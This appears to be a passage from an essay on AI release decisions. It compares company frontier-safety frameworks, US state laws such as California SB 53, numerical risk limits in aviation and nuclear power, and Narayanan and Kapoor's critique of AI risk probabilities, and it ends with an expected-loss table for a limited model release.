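OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the requirement to minimize risks also applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are needed. The standard concerns risk and not just capability, but it contains no number. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very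 unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the European code, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

Company policies also have to account for rivals' releases. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the new version left room for releasing a "critical risk" model if another company had already released a similar one. The reasoning is that a release matters less if the danger already exists. Suppose similar models are already available, and the chance of a severe incident is 5% if a developer holds its model back and 6% if it releases the model. The release adds one percentage point, which is below the 2% threshold. But if five developers reason this way one after another, together they add about five points without any of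 them breaking its own rule.

Anthropic gave this collective problem as its reason for the changes in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards that would keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that the company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

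A later revision addresses part of that last concern. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick only reviewers who will agree. The revision doesn't specify how the company should act if the reviewers disagree.

### American state laws

California's law, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), applies its main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they review risk assessments before deploying a model. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

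The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several specified ways. This definition is precise about the harm but gives no number for the probability, which could be 0.1% or 20%. So all five evaluators could agree on what would count as a catastrophe and still disagree about whether this model poses a catastrophic risk under the law.

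The law lets developers disregard information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Developers therefore can't disregard information just because a competitor's chatbot already provides it, as they could if it were in a textbook.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that gave the panel's median and left out a minority estimate of 20% might mislead readers, but the developer could argue that the median is a reasonable summary.

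New York requires the same frameworks and reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026. It goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the audits begin in 2028 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but can't check whether the company exceeded a numerical threshold if the framework doesn't contain one.

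*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular test score into law, since new models may soon saturate the test. It is a weaker argument against limiting the probability of harm, because a 2% chance of 50 deaths means the same thing whatever the model can do.

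### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries do have such limits. Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a single aircraft in constant flight, that is about once in 114,000 years.

Nuclear regulators were more reluctant to use numerical probabilities. American regulators had once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In the 1960s experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was very improbable. The first full attempt to calculate the probabilities, a 1975 study known as WASH-1400, drew heavy criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly disowned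 it in 1979. Yet the study had found that much of the danger came from combinations of small faults rather than the single large failures that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the commission partly disowned the study, began with small faults. The commission now uses a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors.

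This benchmark is far stricter than the threshold in the AI example. It allows a yearly probability of 0.01%, so even evaluator A's 0.1% would be ten times the limit. It also covers accidents that harm nobody outside the plant.

AI regulators can't simply copy the number. Engineers can measure how often a pump or valve fails and calculate the probability of an accident from those measurements, although human error is harder to predict. AI evaluators instead have to judge what attackers will attempt, and attackers adapt. A developer facing a 0.01% limit could also get below it on paper by dividing the route to a catastrophe into more steps. Five steps with a 10% chance each give 0.001%, and nobody could easily show that the true figure was higher.

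WASH-1400 is a better precedent for making estimates than for choosing a limit. It had to state its assumptions, so critics could attack specific ones and later studies could correct them. Murray and colleagues argue that in AI, too, numbers make it easier to locate a disagreement and notice a failed prediction. For example, if evaluators predict that cyberattack losses will rise tenfold and they don't rise at all, the evaluators have to explain why they were wrong.

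### The objection that the probabilities are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole approach for one important question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They start from political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that does not depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability, and think each fails here:

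- *Past cases.* Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and the proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species, reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- *Theory.* Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.
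- *Personal judgment.* Without cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

A good track record would not justify trusting these guesses, they argue, because it cannot show whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, someone would have to score about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score or a trillion with the Brier score.

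Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck has a large effect on the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than any AI evaluator has answered, but it is achievable. A more serious problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

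Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters a reason to err on the high side. They fear that a government could justify almost any restriction by multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary or that it would increase the danger. The threshold formula supports this reply. Anyone who allows a release acts as if *p* were below *C*/*H*, and refusing to estimate *p* leaves that assumption in place but unstated.

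Part of the dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor find reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden falls on those who want restrictions. The European code puts it on the developer, who must justify why a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. An unreliable risk estimate is therefore a reason to allow the release under the first view and a reason to wait under the second.

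Their argument also concerns a much broader question than whether to release one model. Evaluators of a single model estimate the risk of a defined harm over a year, can test some of the steps that lead to it, and have a clear baseline in the same year without the release. Another of the essay's readers doubted that any such baseline exists for AI risk as a whole, because developers make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and that people can usefully forecast less extreme events. Their argument applies more directly to a regulator who blocks a model, and who would need more than a panel's average to justify doing so.

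Their advice to governments is to choose policies that work across a range of possible risks, and a company can often do the same. Suppose the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, at a cost of 0.2 units in lost sales, and that this would cut the probability of harm by 90%. The expected losses under each evaluator's estimate would be:

| Evaluator | Full release | Limited release | Wait |
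|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1 |
| B (0.5%) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C (1%) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D (5%) | 2.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| E (20%) | 10.00 | 1.20 | 1 |

Limited release is the best option for B, C and D. A prefers releasing the model to everyone and E prefers waiting, but both consider limited release at most 0.2 units worse than their first choice. The board no longer has to choose between the mean and the median, because limited release has the lowest expected loss under both. But it has to find out whether vetting customers removes 90% of the risk, a narrower question that evaluators can partly test.
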